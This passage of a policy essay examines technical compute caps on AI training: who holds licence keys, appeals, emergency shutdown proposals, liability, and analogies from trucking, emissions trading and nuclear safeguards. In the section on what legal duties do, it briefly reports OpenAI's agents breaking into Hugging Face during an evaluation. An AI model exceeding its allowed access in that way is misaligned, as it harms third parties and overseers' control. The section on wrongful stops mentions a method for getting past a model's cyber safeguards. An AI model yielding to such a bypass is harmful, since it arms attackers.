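A simpler remedy would be to keep the allowances small. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day. If each licence covered only that much, the issuer could carry out a court's decision within a day, and could restore the cap as quickly if a higher court reversed it. But any failure at the issuer, or any dispute about what the court had ordered, could also stop every chip within a day.

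## Who sets the limit, who can appeal and who is responsible

Whoever issues the licences that keep chips running can stop a training run, whether or not the law entitles them to. A court or ministry may have the authority to stop the same run but be able to do so only by ordering someone else to act. The designers of a technical cap largely decide who can stop a run when they choose who holds the signing key, but only the law can determine who has the authority to do so.

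On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Commerce had the authority to give the order but depended on Anthropic to cut off access. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. The same thing could happen to a training run if the only available control were too imprecise to follow the legal order.

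### How a developer would contest a refusal

Suppose a developer wants to do a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations and is not allowed to. Under a licensing law, an official makes that decision and signs a letter. A US agency generally has to give reasons, and a court can overturn an arbitrary decision. EU institutions must also give reasons, and the company has two months to challenge the decision in court. Because the run hasn't started, the developer can use its chips for something else in the meantime.

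Under a technical cap, the chips halt partway through a training run, and the developer first has to find out who was responsible for the halt. If the manufacturer holds the signing key, the developer may have little to rely on except the sales contract, because the American constitutional right to due process binds governments, not private companies. A cloud provider's terms of service usually let it suspend accounts. If a public agency holds the key, the developer has much the same rights as under a licensing law, but its machines are idle while it exercises those rights.

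An allowance may run out without anyone having decided anything, for example because a request got lost, and it is harder to appeal against silence than against a decision. American courts can order an agency to act if it has delayed unreasonably. In the EU, a company must formally call on the institution to act and then give it two months before suing. A statute could avoid this problem by treating any request unanswered after 24 hours as a refusal, which the developer could then appeal.

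A legal order doesn't guarantee a fair process either. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government published neither the June order nor its reasons. The Commerce Department issued the order as an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that immediately requires a company to get an export licence. Bloomberg published the letter four days later. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in a few countries, including Russia and China, but covered foreign nationals from every country. The essay also questions whether the order was lawful, because someone who sends a prompt and reads the answer never receives the model itself.

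S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said no other agency had reviewed the order and none had to. Congress has also exempted most export control decisions from the ordinary procedure for judicial review, so a challenger must usually argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. A week later, Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that Commerce had ended the controls after a review.

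R Street Institute's *The Fable fiasco* notes that an executive order issued earlier in June had explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing of frontier models. By October, Conner (2026) was describing the administration's arrangements in *The Many Open Questions* as a de facto licensing system with an unpublished framework. Such a system is close to the worst of both approaches for developers, because an official can refuse them permission under a rule they can't read.

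### Wrongful stops and the wait for review

People still disagree about whether the June stop was wrongful. David Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and revealed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. A reviewer would have needed time to test the models before choosing between these accounts.

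The cost of delaying a training run is fairly easy to estimate. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^26 operations at $70 million. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would take 29 days to perform them, at about $2.4 million a day. If the chips stopped for 18 days, as long as the June controls lasted, the developer would pay about $43 million for idle machines. It might also lose its lead over competitors, and American law often makes it difficult to recover such losses from the government.

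If a developer could continue a training run until its appeal was heard, a 29-day wait would allow it to perform another 10^26 operations. A cap of 10^26 would in effect become a cap of 2 × 10^26 for any developer willing to file an appeal, however weak.

A short deadline for review makes both possible errors tolerable. If a reviewer had to decide within three days, wrongly stopping a training run would cost about $7 million, and wrongly letting it continue would put it about 10% over the cap. A reviewer could probably check in three days whether an allowance was miscounted, but deciding whether a model is dangerous might take much longer. A cap that depends only on compute is therefore easier to review quickly than one that also depends on capability.

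### Searches and trade secrets

The law restricts how an authority can get the information it needs to set and enforce a limit. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) ask who would do the verifying, how they would keep the information secure, and whether collecting it would violate privacy or proprietary interests.

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment protects businesses against unreasonable searches. A cloud customer usually can't object when the government obtains the provider's billing records, but the provider can. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles law that let police inspect hotels' guest registers on demand, because it gave hotel owners no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before complying. A law that let officials inspect cloud records on demand might fail for the same reason. The Court has made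 an exception for a few closely regulated industries, such as firearms dealing and mining, but it is unclear whether AI training would qualify.

A meter that continuously reports from a developer's own data centre is more intrusive than a request for a bill. The best way to reduce the intrusion is to collect less. If the meter sends only a signed total, officials learn how much computation took place without seeing the code or the data. Bernabei and colleagues recommend limiting collection in this way, but the information they say a regulator might take includes snapshots of the model's parameters. That seems like too much, because the parameters are what a thief would want. It would be safer to collect hashes of the snapshots and leave the originals with the developer.

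Even total training compute can be commercially sensitive, since leading developers keep it secret. In a 1984 case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may have to pay compensation if it discloses secrets it promised to protect. The ruling doesn't prevent a regulator from demanding a compute figure, but it is a reason to keep the figure confidential, as California does with incident reports. The public then can't check how the regulator uses the figure.

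It is also unclear how far a government can make a manufacturer help. In 2016 the FBI tried to force Apple to help it get into a suspected terrorist's iPhone. Apple fought the demand, and the FBI paid somebody else to break into the phone before the courts settled the matter. A regulator that wanted Nvidia to add a stop function to chips already in use could face the same dispute, and would be wise to get explicit authority from the legislature first.

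### Who holds the keys

A signing key that controls a country's AI chips would be a very attractive target. A thief could use it to license prohibited training runs, and a saboteur who destroyed it could stop every chip that needed its licence renewed. Splitting the authority between several key-holders reduces these risks, but how much depends on how many of them must agree.

Suppose each key has a 5% chance of being stolen each year, and each key-holder has a 5% chance of being unreachable when a licence falls due. If these events are independent, the risks are as follows.

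| Signatures needed | Chance that thieves can issue licences | Chance that absences block a renewal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

Requiring all five signatures almost eliminates theft but makes accidental shutdowns common. Requiring three of five keeps both risks low. The real risks are probably higher, because the key-holders may use the same software, so one flaw could expose all the keys at once.

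The voting rule also determines who can abuse the system. Petrie and colleagues suggested that renewing FlexHEG's licences might require approval from all or most of a group of governments. Requiring all of them would let any one government stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign, while requiring most would let a majority withhold licences from a minority. If chips instead ran until they received a stop order, a unanimity rule would let any one government keep every chip running by refusing to approve the order. Designers therefore have to choose whether a deadlock should stop the chips or leave them on, and a cap meant to prevent catastrophes would presumably stop them.

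Splitting a key among several holders provides little protection if they all answer to the same person. In the 1990s, the American government developed the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let officials decrypt them with a key split between two federal agencies. This did not reassure critics, because both agencies belonged to the same government. A researcher then found that users could get around the arrangement, and the project failed.

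Better security would also not stop a legitimate key-holder from favouring some companies over others. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no apparent plans to apply the June controls to other models with comparable cyber capabilities, and that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic, publicly celebrated them. Sacks described the order as a reluctant last resort. Whichever account is right, an official who held a signing key could, without sending a letter, put similar pressure on a company by being slow to renew its allowance.

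One safeguard is to limit what the key can do. For instance, it could grant operations according to a published formula, with no option to disable a named customer. A public log of every renewal and refusal would make favouritism easier to detect, although it would also reveal roughly how much computing each company used. The open-source designs that Petrie and colleagues recommend would help too, but outsiders would still need a way to confirm that the factory had built the published design. Ansari points out that concentrating enforcement in one processor makes it easier to protect physically but creates a single point of failure.

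### Chips that another government can switch off

Foreign buyers also worry that the key-holder may be a rival state. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in advanced chips and American experts' statements that location-tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature. Ansari's later review puts remote shutdown at the research stage. The summons shows that a control can damage trust in a chip even before the control has been built.

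Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and a few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post rejecting kill switches altogether. He argued that any built-in way to disable a chip is a weakness that hackers and hostile states could exploit, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. He distinguished kill switches from features that owners choose to use, such as finding or wiping a lost phone. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this position, but the security argument doesn't depend on its motives.

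The distinction between an owner's tool and a government's has become less clear since Nvidia decided to make its Fleet Intelligence service compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States. Checking where chips are is very different from switching them off, but a foreign government might reasonably ask what else a compulsory service could later be used to do.

Distrust of American control extends beyond China. Bernabei and colleagues quote France's AI Commission as saying that President Biden's executive order helped in "reinforcing American dominance". *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites figures that put about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in the United States and about 15% in China, leaving about a tenth for everyone else. Most governments would therefore have little influence over a chip-based cap that applied to them. Gomes argues that restricting access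 without providing a supervised alternative pushes users towards smuggled chips and unmonitored providers.

The best reply to this distrust is to give up remote control and rely on evidence of tampering. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which Ansari uses as a model, puts seals and cameras on nuclear material but has no switch to turn off a reactor. A sealed meter on a chip could work similarly. A foreign owner could run the chip however it liked, and inspectors would learn afterwards if the owner had broken the seal or exceeded an agreed limit.

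The weakness is that a developer could start and finish a 29-day run between visits if inspectors came once every three months. Monthly visits would help, and so would a meter that sent a signed total every day, but neither would stop a government that had decided to break the agreement. The other governments would have to respond with sanctions or diplomacy. Even so, a sealed meter is more useful than an off-switch because China and France will install the meter but not the off-switch.

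International agreement may also take longer than the engineering. Bernabei and colleagues note that seven years passed between the first American proposal for international control of nuclear material and President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech, and that the IAEA's statute took another four years to negotiate and bring into force. Those 11 years are longer than the five and a half to eight years that Aarne and colleagues allowed for developing and deploying on-chip meters.

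### Emergency stops, before or after a court hearing

Some dangers may not leave time for an ordinary appeal, and two proposals from late 2026 disagree about what should happen then. California's November recommendations would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The governor also wants companies to have verified protocols for shutting down their own models, so that they could carry out such an order. The recommendations are not law, but Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

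Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published in October, would require the Commerce Department to petition a federal court to block a model's release or use, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk that a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

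Each proposal guards against a different mistake. Suppose a court takes five days to decide. Wrongly stopping a training run on 100,000 H100s for that long would cost about $12 million, while waiting could lead to $1 billion in damage if the danger is real. On those figures, stopping first is cheaper whenever the chance of disaster during the wait is more than about 1.2%. But if the state stopped a widely used model and the interruption cost the company and its customers $100 million a day, the break-even chance would be 50%. Anthropic's draft concerns models at release or in use, where wrongful stops are most expensive, so the case for hearing from a judge first is stronger there than for training.

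Critics say the draft sets too high a bar for blocking a model. According to Stanciuc, the journalist Shakeel Hashim compared it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, partly because Anthropic's draft would make blocking much harder. The process also looks slow for an imminent risk. Independent evaluators would have up to 72 hours to report one to Commerce, and only then could its lawyers start preparing a petition. A court need not add much delay, because judges can issue temporary orders within hours, but the government would still have to gather its evidence, most of which the developer would hold.

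The draft would presumably prevent another secret letter like the one in June, which counts in its favour. Shortly before that letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that governments should be able to block dangerous models, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic has an interest in making itself hard to shut down, but it also has recent experience of why such protection matters. It has said it will rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws.

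US mining law offers a compromise. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a statute that let inspectors halt a surface mine at once if it endangered the public, partly because the owner could get a decision on temporary relief within five days. A similar rule for AI would let the authority stop a training run immediately, but the order would lapse unless the authority justified it to a judge within a few days. If the chips needed licences to resume, the law would have to require the issuer to restore those licences when the order lapsed.

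The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, distinguishes more clearly than either proposal between the ability to stop a system and the authority to order a stop. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so in certain emergencies. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) gives the maximum penalties as $2 million a day for lacking a switch and $20 million a day for disobeying an order. Nobody could steal a key from the government because it would not hold one, but stopping a system would depend on the company's cooperation. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, now chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants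 Congress to pass the bill before the new session.

Courts could also order a stop without any new statute. *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026) reports that four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in November to freeze frontier development. In such a case, a judge would decide on a request from private groups, with no specialist agency in between.

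### When an approved control fails

Suppose the law forbids training runs above 10^26 operations, and a regulator has approved a meter that turns out to record only 80 of every 100 operations. The chips stop when the meter reads 10^26, but by then the developer has performed 1.25 × 10^26 operations. The run has exceeded the legal limit even though nobody interfered with the meter.

The developer exceeded the cap, so it is in breach under a strict prohibition, but under deemed compliance it may have a complete defence because it used the approved device. A sensible statute would withdraw that defence from a developer that knew, or should have known, about the fault. The engineers would know the model's size and the amount of training data, so they should have been able to calculate a figure near 1.25 × 10^26 with the 6ND formula. Even then the case could be difficult, because the European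 Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, and the developer could plausibly say it attributed the gap to error in its own estimate.

The manufacturer could also be held responsible, but official approval may protect it. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that patients generally could not bring state-law claims over the safety of a medical device that had passed the federal government's most rigorous review. That decision rested on a clause in the medical device statute, and Congress could include or omit a similar clause for chips. The EU's new product liability directive covers software as well as hardware and applies to products sold from December 2026. It lets individuals claim for injury or damaged property, but a victim would have to link a meter's miscount to harm that a model caused months later.

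The regulator that approved the meter would be hard to sue, because American law protects officials' policy judgements. But in 1988 the Supreme Court allowed a claim that officials had licensed a polio vaccine without first receiving test data that the rules required. A regulator could therefore be liable for skipping a mandatory test of the meter, but probably not for making a poor judgement after carrying out every test.

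Evidence that somebody had tampered with a chip would help to identify who was responsible. The law could presume that the owner of a chip with a broken seal was at fault unless the owner proved otherwise. A cloud provider controls the building and its customer controls the work done on the chips, so their contract would need to specify who is responsible for the seal. Gomes observes that hardware controls don't create accountability by themselves, and lists others who might owe damages or penalties when AI governance fails, including companies that deploy modified models and compute providers that don't check their customers properly.

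With so many possible defendants, each could blame the others while victims waited. International nuclear conventions avoid this by making a plant's operator liable for an accident even when a supplier's part failed. An AI law could likewise make the developer liable to victims and let the developer recover the money from the chip maker under their contract. The developer would sometimes pay for a fault it couldn't have detected, so the law would probably have to require insurance. Insurers would then want to do their own inspections of the meters.

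## Can a technical control replace the legal duty?

A technical cap that depends on courts, insurers and a licence issuer would not save a government much law. A legislature might still prefer it if it worked better than the duty it replaced. The best argument for repealing a legal duty and relying on a technical control has four premises:

1. The duty exists to prevent certain training runs.
2. The control reliably prevents those runs.
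3. The control can tell those runs from the ones the law permits.
4. The duty does nothing else worth keeping.

If all four are true, the duty is redundant. Otherwise, repealing it loses something, though the loss may be small. The argument works much better for a flat ban on enormous training runs than for a duty to report incidents.

### Why some people would rather trust a machine

Reports from developers can be false or late. Under the EU's AI Act, notice of a 26-day run could lawfully arrive on the seventeenth day, and SB 27 would rely on companies' unverified figures for its first 18 months. A meter could instead send a signed total every day. Punishment also comes late, after a developer has finished a dangerous model, when thieves can copy its parameters and no court can recover every copy.

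Competition makes the problem worse. O'Gara and colleagues describe a security dilemma, in which a company that suspects its competitors of breaking a rule may break it too for fear of falling behind, even if the suspicion is wrong. Rival governments face the same dilemma, with no court above them to settle it. A signed reading from hardware that both sides had inspected could reassure them where a promise would not.

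Al Ramiah and colleagues take this reasoning furthest in their plan for a global pause, which aims to make dangerous development "not only illegal but logistically and technically infeasible". Even their plan depends on law. They compare it to a tripod whose legs are technical limits, tracking of chips and users, and regulation, and they expect it to collapse if any leg is missing. Without a clear rule, they point out, an inspector cannot know what counts as a violation.

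They also compare their system to taxation, where a tax code sets the rules, employers withhold tax from wages, and auditors check the results. Withholding is a better precedent for replacing a duty than they suggest. Most British employees never file a tax return, because the duty has largely moved to their employer, who deducts the tax and reports their pay to the government. This works because the employer usually knows all the relevant facts and the law requires it to report them.

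A chip meter could relieve some developers of reporting if the law required a chip maker or cloud provider to submit the readings. But a developer that trains on two clouds, starts from somebody else's model and buys synthetic data would still have to report, just as a taxpayer with two jobs and a flat to let still has to file a return.

### Few duties exist to prevent a training run

None of the laws passed so far in the EU, South Korea, California, New York and Illinois forbids a training run because of its size. A developer in California may train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations as long as it publishes and reports what SB 53 requires. Installing chips that stopped the run at 10^26 would in effect impose a new and much stricter law, because they would block training that the legislature decided to allow.

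A cap would also defeat what Ziosi and colleagues see as the purpose of SB 53, which is to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. A training run that stops halfway produces little evidence about what the finished model would have done.

A compute meter would not satisfy the reporting duties in SB 53, although a supporter of technical controls could argue that it might replace such duties by doing the reporting itself. The meter would give the state a compute total, which the law does not require, but none of the risk assessments, safety frameworks or incident reports that the law does require.

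The EU's notification duty is a better candidate for replacement. An automatic alert that a project had passed 10^25 FLOP could replace part of the notice under Article 52, and would probably arrive sooner. A provider that wanted to argue that its model posed no systemic risk would still need to submit that argument itself. The duty under the revoked American order would have been harder to replace because it covered planned runs, which a meter can't detect.

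Some proposals are meant to prevent training, but under a licensing law officials can also use the application to improve a project. Suppose an authority receives ten applications, refuses one, and tells four other developers to tighten their security before it approves them. Chips that run only with a licence would enforce the refusal and make the developers take the conditions seriously, but the security improvements would still come from officials reading the applications and asking questions.

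Outright bans come closer to the first premise, but not all of them are about compute. The bill by Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence, which is a level of ability. A compute cap could enforce that ban only if everyone agreed on how many operations superintelligence takes, and better training methods would keep lowering that number. SB 27 limits the share of a company's computing that goes into research, so a chip enforcing it would have to detect the purpose of each job.

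A technical control is best suited to replacing a legal rule that prohibits training above a set number of operations, such as a treaty banning any run above 10^28 FLOP, because the law and the hardware would limit the same quantity. Nobody has enacted such a rule.

### Whether a control stops the right runs

No AI chip can yet enforce a compute limit against an owner determined to defeat it, so the second premise is a prediction. Location checks are the most advanced controls that involve the chips themselves, and the people who study them have modest hopes. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told Tavenner that preventing all smuggling would be impossible. Location checks can give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

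An imperfect control is still worth having alongside a legal duty. Suppose a technical cap would stop 90% of attempts at a prohibited run, and the threat of prosecution would independently deter 90% of the developers who might try. Either alone would let 10% through, but together they would let through 1%. The benefit shrinks if the two fail in the same cases, as they would with a government that ignored the law and could also defeat the hardware.

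The third premise becomes easier to satisfy as the limit rises. Near 10^26 FLOP, it fails for ordinary projects because the meter's count can differ from the count under the statute by 39% or more. If the limit were 10^28 FLOP and the largest permitted projects used 10^27, a gap of that size would not matter. Other computing on the same chips could still use up the allowance, so the system would have to identify which chips were working together on training.

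### What else a legal duty does

The fourth premise is the weakest. A legal duty and a technical control serve some of the same purposes, but each is better suited to different ones.

| Function | Legal duty | Technical control |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing runs | Bans and licences deter through penalties; reporting duties don't forbid anything | Could stop a run at a set total, but only on chips that have the control |
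| Detecting breaches | Relies on honest reports, employees who speak up, and audits | Signed readings could expose a false total; computing elsewhere goes unseen |
| Informing about risks and incidents | Can require test results, security plans and accounts of failures | Supplies quantities, locations and signs of tampering |
| Adapting | Slow to amend, but officials and courts can handle unforeseen cases | A new limit can take effect quickly; a new kind of measurement may need new chips |
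| Assigning responsibility | Specifies who must act and who pays | Supplies evidence of what happened |

Much of the information governments need is about what happens after training. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. They were running on finished models, so a cap on training compute would not have stopped them, and a training meter would not have detected the break-in. SB 53 didn't lead to a report either, but the legislature can fix that by changing the law's definition of an incident.

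A duty to report risks also makes a company look for them. A developer that has to summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks must either do the assessment or lie about it and risk a penalty. Somebody has to sign the summary, and if it is false, engineers who know this may object.

SB 53 gives those engineers some protection. It bars retaliation against employees who work on critical safety risks and report a violation of the law or a serious danger to the public, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. If California repealed the other duties, employees could still report dangers, but they would have far fewer violations to report. Employees often know things that hardware doesn't record, such as whether managers ignored a failed safety test.

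The reports would also help set the cap. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose lowering their compute threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of ability with less compute than earlier models needed. To do that, an expert panel would need the test results and the compute totals, which leading developers usually keep secret. A government that repealed its reporting duties after installing the cap would find it harder to know when the cap was out of date.

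Responsibility is also hard to build into a device. In *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (*Fortune*), Caro (2026) writes that Nvidia grew rich without knowing where its chips went. Better tracking would give Nvidia that information, but only a law can require the company to check where its chips go or punish it for ignoring what it finds.

Supporters of replacement can fairly argue that reporting duties have achieved little so far. California has published nothing about the incidents it has reviewed, South Korea's maximum fine is trivial, and SB 53 mostly codified what the leading companies already did. If the duties never produce anything better, repealing them would do little harm. But most of these faults come from how the laws were drafted, and legislatures can correct them in a year or two, whereas on-chip meters would take more than five years to become widespread, based on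 estimates by Aarne and colleagues.

### Truck drivers and their electronic logs

Governments already use machines to measure compliance with rules or enforce them in other fields. One of the closest parallels is the electronic logging device, which the United States has required in most long-distance trucks since December 2017.

American truck drivers may generally drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour period, after 10 hours off duty. They used to record their hours on paper, which made cheating easy. An electronic device now connects to the engine and automatically records when the truck is moving, how far it goes and where it is. It does not stop the truck when the 11 hours are up. A driver delayed by unexpected bad weather can lawfully drive for up to two more hours and explain why in the log.

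The Transportation Department predicted that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and save 26 lives a year. Business researchers Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller tested this prediction in *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring* (2021). Most large trucking companies had installed the devices before the deadline, so the researchers could compare them with small companies that installed the devices because they had to.

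The devices made more drivers obey the hours rule. The share of roadside inspections that found violations fell from about 6% to about 3% once full enforcement began in April 2018. But the researchers found no fall in crashes, and small companies' drivers got more citations for speeding and other unsafe driving. Drivers who could no longer work past the limit probably drove faster to cover the same distance.

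A compute meter could have a similar effect. Developers who could no longer understate their operations would try to get more capability from each operation, for example through distillation or better data. The meter might make compute reports much more accurate without making the models any safer. The parallel isn't exact, because the dangers of tired driving are well understood and officials had millions of inspections to learn from.

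The device can detect driving, but the driver has to report whether time spent parked was rest or unpaid waiting at a warehouse. Similarly, a developer has to report what its chips were working on.

### Smokestacks under a cap

The US Acid Rain Program is the best example of machines making a numerical cap work. In 1990 Congress decided to cut sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations to roughly half their 1980 level. Each station needed an allowance for every ton it emitted, and stations could trade allowances. The number issued each year eventually fell to 8.95 million.

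Instruments in power stations' smokestacks measured sulphur dioxide at least every 15 minutes, and operators sent the data to the Environmental Protection Agency every quarter. If a station emitted more than its allowances covered, its operator owed an automatic penalty of $2,000 a ton, adjusted for inflation, and had to make up the excess the following year. Almost every station complied. Emissions from American power stations fell from 15.7 million tons in 1990 to about 5 million in 2010, although later pollution rules and cheap low-sulphur coal also contributed.

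Here a meter replaced much of the argument over how much each company had polluted. The statute still imposed the duty to hold allowances, and the meter did not stop any power station. Congress also provided that if an operator had no readings and could not satisfy the EPA about what had happened, the law would treat the station as if it had been running without pollution controls, so an operator gained nothing from a broken meter.

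AI training resembles power-plant emissions in some ways, since a few large, fixed installations account for most of it. But Congress wanted to reduce sulphur dioxide itself, and a ton of it does much the same damage whatever the electricity was for. The EPA could therefore rely on instruments to answer the main question. A training run of 10^26 operations may produce a weather model or a weapon, so counting operations doesn't measure the harm.

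### Seals, cameras and state declarations

Nuclear safeguards use technical controls to check what countries declare. Countries without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must tell the International Atomic Energy Agency how much nuclear material they have and where it is. The agency compares those accounts with its own measurements. It has well over a thousand cameras and uses tens of thousands of seals to show whether anyone has opened a container or a door between inspections. It aims to detect the loss of eight kilograms of separated plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, within about a month. Training runs for the most advanced AI models usually last two to four months, so monthly checks could catch most of them before they finished.

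North Korea's case shows why declarations are useful. In 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation, but samples taken by International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors indicated that it had done so several times. Because North Korea had declared a specific figure, the IAEA could challenge the declaration as false and had grounds to demand access to other sites. The measurements couldn't make North Korea cooperate, however. It refused access and in 1993 announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

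Iraq showed the opposite weakness, which is that seals and cameras work only at the sites where somebody has put them. Inspectors had been checking Iraq's declared material for years, but they learnt the extent of its secret enrichment programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments then changed the law by agreeing on a further protocol that required wider declarations and gave inspectors more access.

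Nuclear safeguards are the closest model for an AI agreement between rival states. AI would be harder to inspect in at least one respect, because plutonium leaves physical traces that inspectors can find years later, while a finished computation leaves very few.

### Limits that the manufacturer removed

In February 2021 Nvidia released a graphics card, the RTX 3060, that detected when it was being used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut the mining speed by about half. Nvidia added the limit because miners were buying so many cards that gamers couldn't get them. Many proposed AI controls would apply to the same kind of chip and would also depend on detecting a type of work.

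Nvidia once mistakenly released software that removed the mining limit, and within about 15 months miners could evade it completely. Nvidia itself removed the limit in October 2022, after Ethereum had stopped using mining.

The example is discouraging, but a cap on AI training would be different. The miners broke no law, and Nvidia had sold the cards to huge numbers of anonymous customers and imposed the limit to keep gamers happy. A regulator would deal with a few known companies and could punish tampering. However, Ethereum mining was a single, unchanging calculation, so it was probably much easier to recognise than AI training.

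DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, used software locks to keep its drones out of restricted airspace, such as around airports. In January 2025 it replaced the locks in the United States with warnings the pilot can dismiss. DJI said responsibility belonged with the operator, and pointed out that American regulators had never required the locks. The locks had also inconvenienced emergency crews and other pilots who had official permission to fly but still needed DJI to unlock their drones.

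The flight restrictions did not change, so pilots still needed permission to enter controlled airspace, and the authorities could still prosecute those who flew without it. If Congress had repealed the restrictions because the locks made them unnecessary, a single software update would have left airports with no protection. A legislature that relied on Nvidia's goodwill to cap training runs would take the same risk.

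### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers may soon order companies to adopt a technical control. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote on it that week. The Senate and the president would also have to approve it.

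The tracking provisions come from the Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025 to combat smuggling. Congress passes a defence bill almost every year, so attaching the act to that bill greatly improved the act's chances. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported the move to add it in July. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026).

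The version that Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June shows how such a law can work. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would require every advanced data-centre chip sent to a foreign country to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal illegal diversion. Despite the name, the mechanism need not be in the chip. The Commerce Department could choose from four options:

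- periodic inspections or inventories at the customer's site
- periodic statements by an American or otherwise reliable company that it controls the chips and can account for all of them
- location checks by timed signals, using secure software
- any other method that the department finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

The requirements could vary by region and by company. If the president signed the June text at the end of December 2026, the main deadlines would be as follows.

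| Time after enactment | Latest date | What Commerce must do |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | July 2027 | Report to Congress on suitable mechanisms |
| 270 days | September 2027 | Propose regulations |
| 1 year | December 2027 | Issue the final rule and require the mechanisms |
| 2 years | December 2028 | Assess whether to strengthen them |
| Up to 4 years | December 2030 | Require stronger mechanisms, if it chooses to |

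These deadlines are longer than in the original bill. Rehman, a blogger who is not a lawyer, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the first mechanisms were originally due in 180 days. Rehman also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, which would give a dishonest customer time to prepare.

The wording on reports has also become weaker. In the March 2026 version that Rehman quotes, the final rule "includes" a duty to tell Commerce when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is where it should be. In the June text, the rule only "may include" one. If Commerce left the duty out, an exporter would still have to install a location check, but that rule would not require it to report that the check had failed for a thousand chips, so officials might not find out.

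The June text of the act would provide a way to check compliance with an export rule that stays in force, and breaking the act would itself violate export control law. The text would not cap training. It does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a geographic lock or any physical change to the hardware, and it does not apply to chips inside the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power.

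A technical control would also need people to administer it. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the version approved in committee would require ten more full-time officials to write the regulations, process licence applications and look for exporters without licences. The cost would be small, averaging $240,000 a year for each official and totalling $12 million through 2031.

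### The dispute over feasibility

The chip industry opposed the act. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) called the act's on-chip mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warned that they could undermine trust in American chips. In a joint letter, CCIA and other industry associations asked Congress to have government and industry experts evaluate the technology before making anything compulsory.

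Nvidia belongs to the Semiconductor Industry Association but seems to have been more optimistic in private than the association. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an *MIT Technology Review* interview with Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act. Foster recalled that Nvidia's representatives responded to the technical proposals with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the act, quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location checks are "technically feasible to develop".

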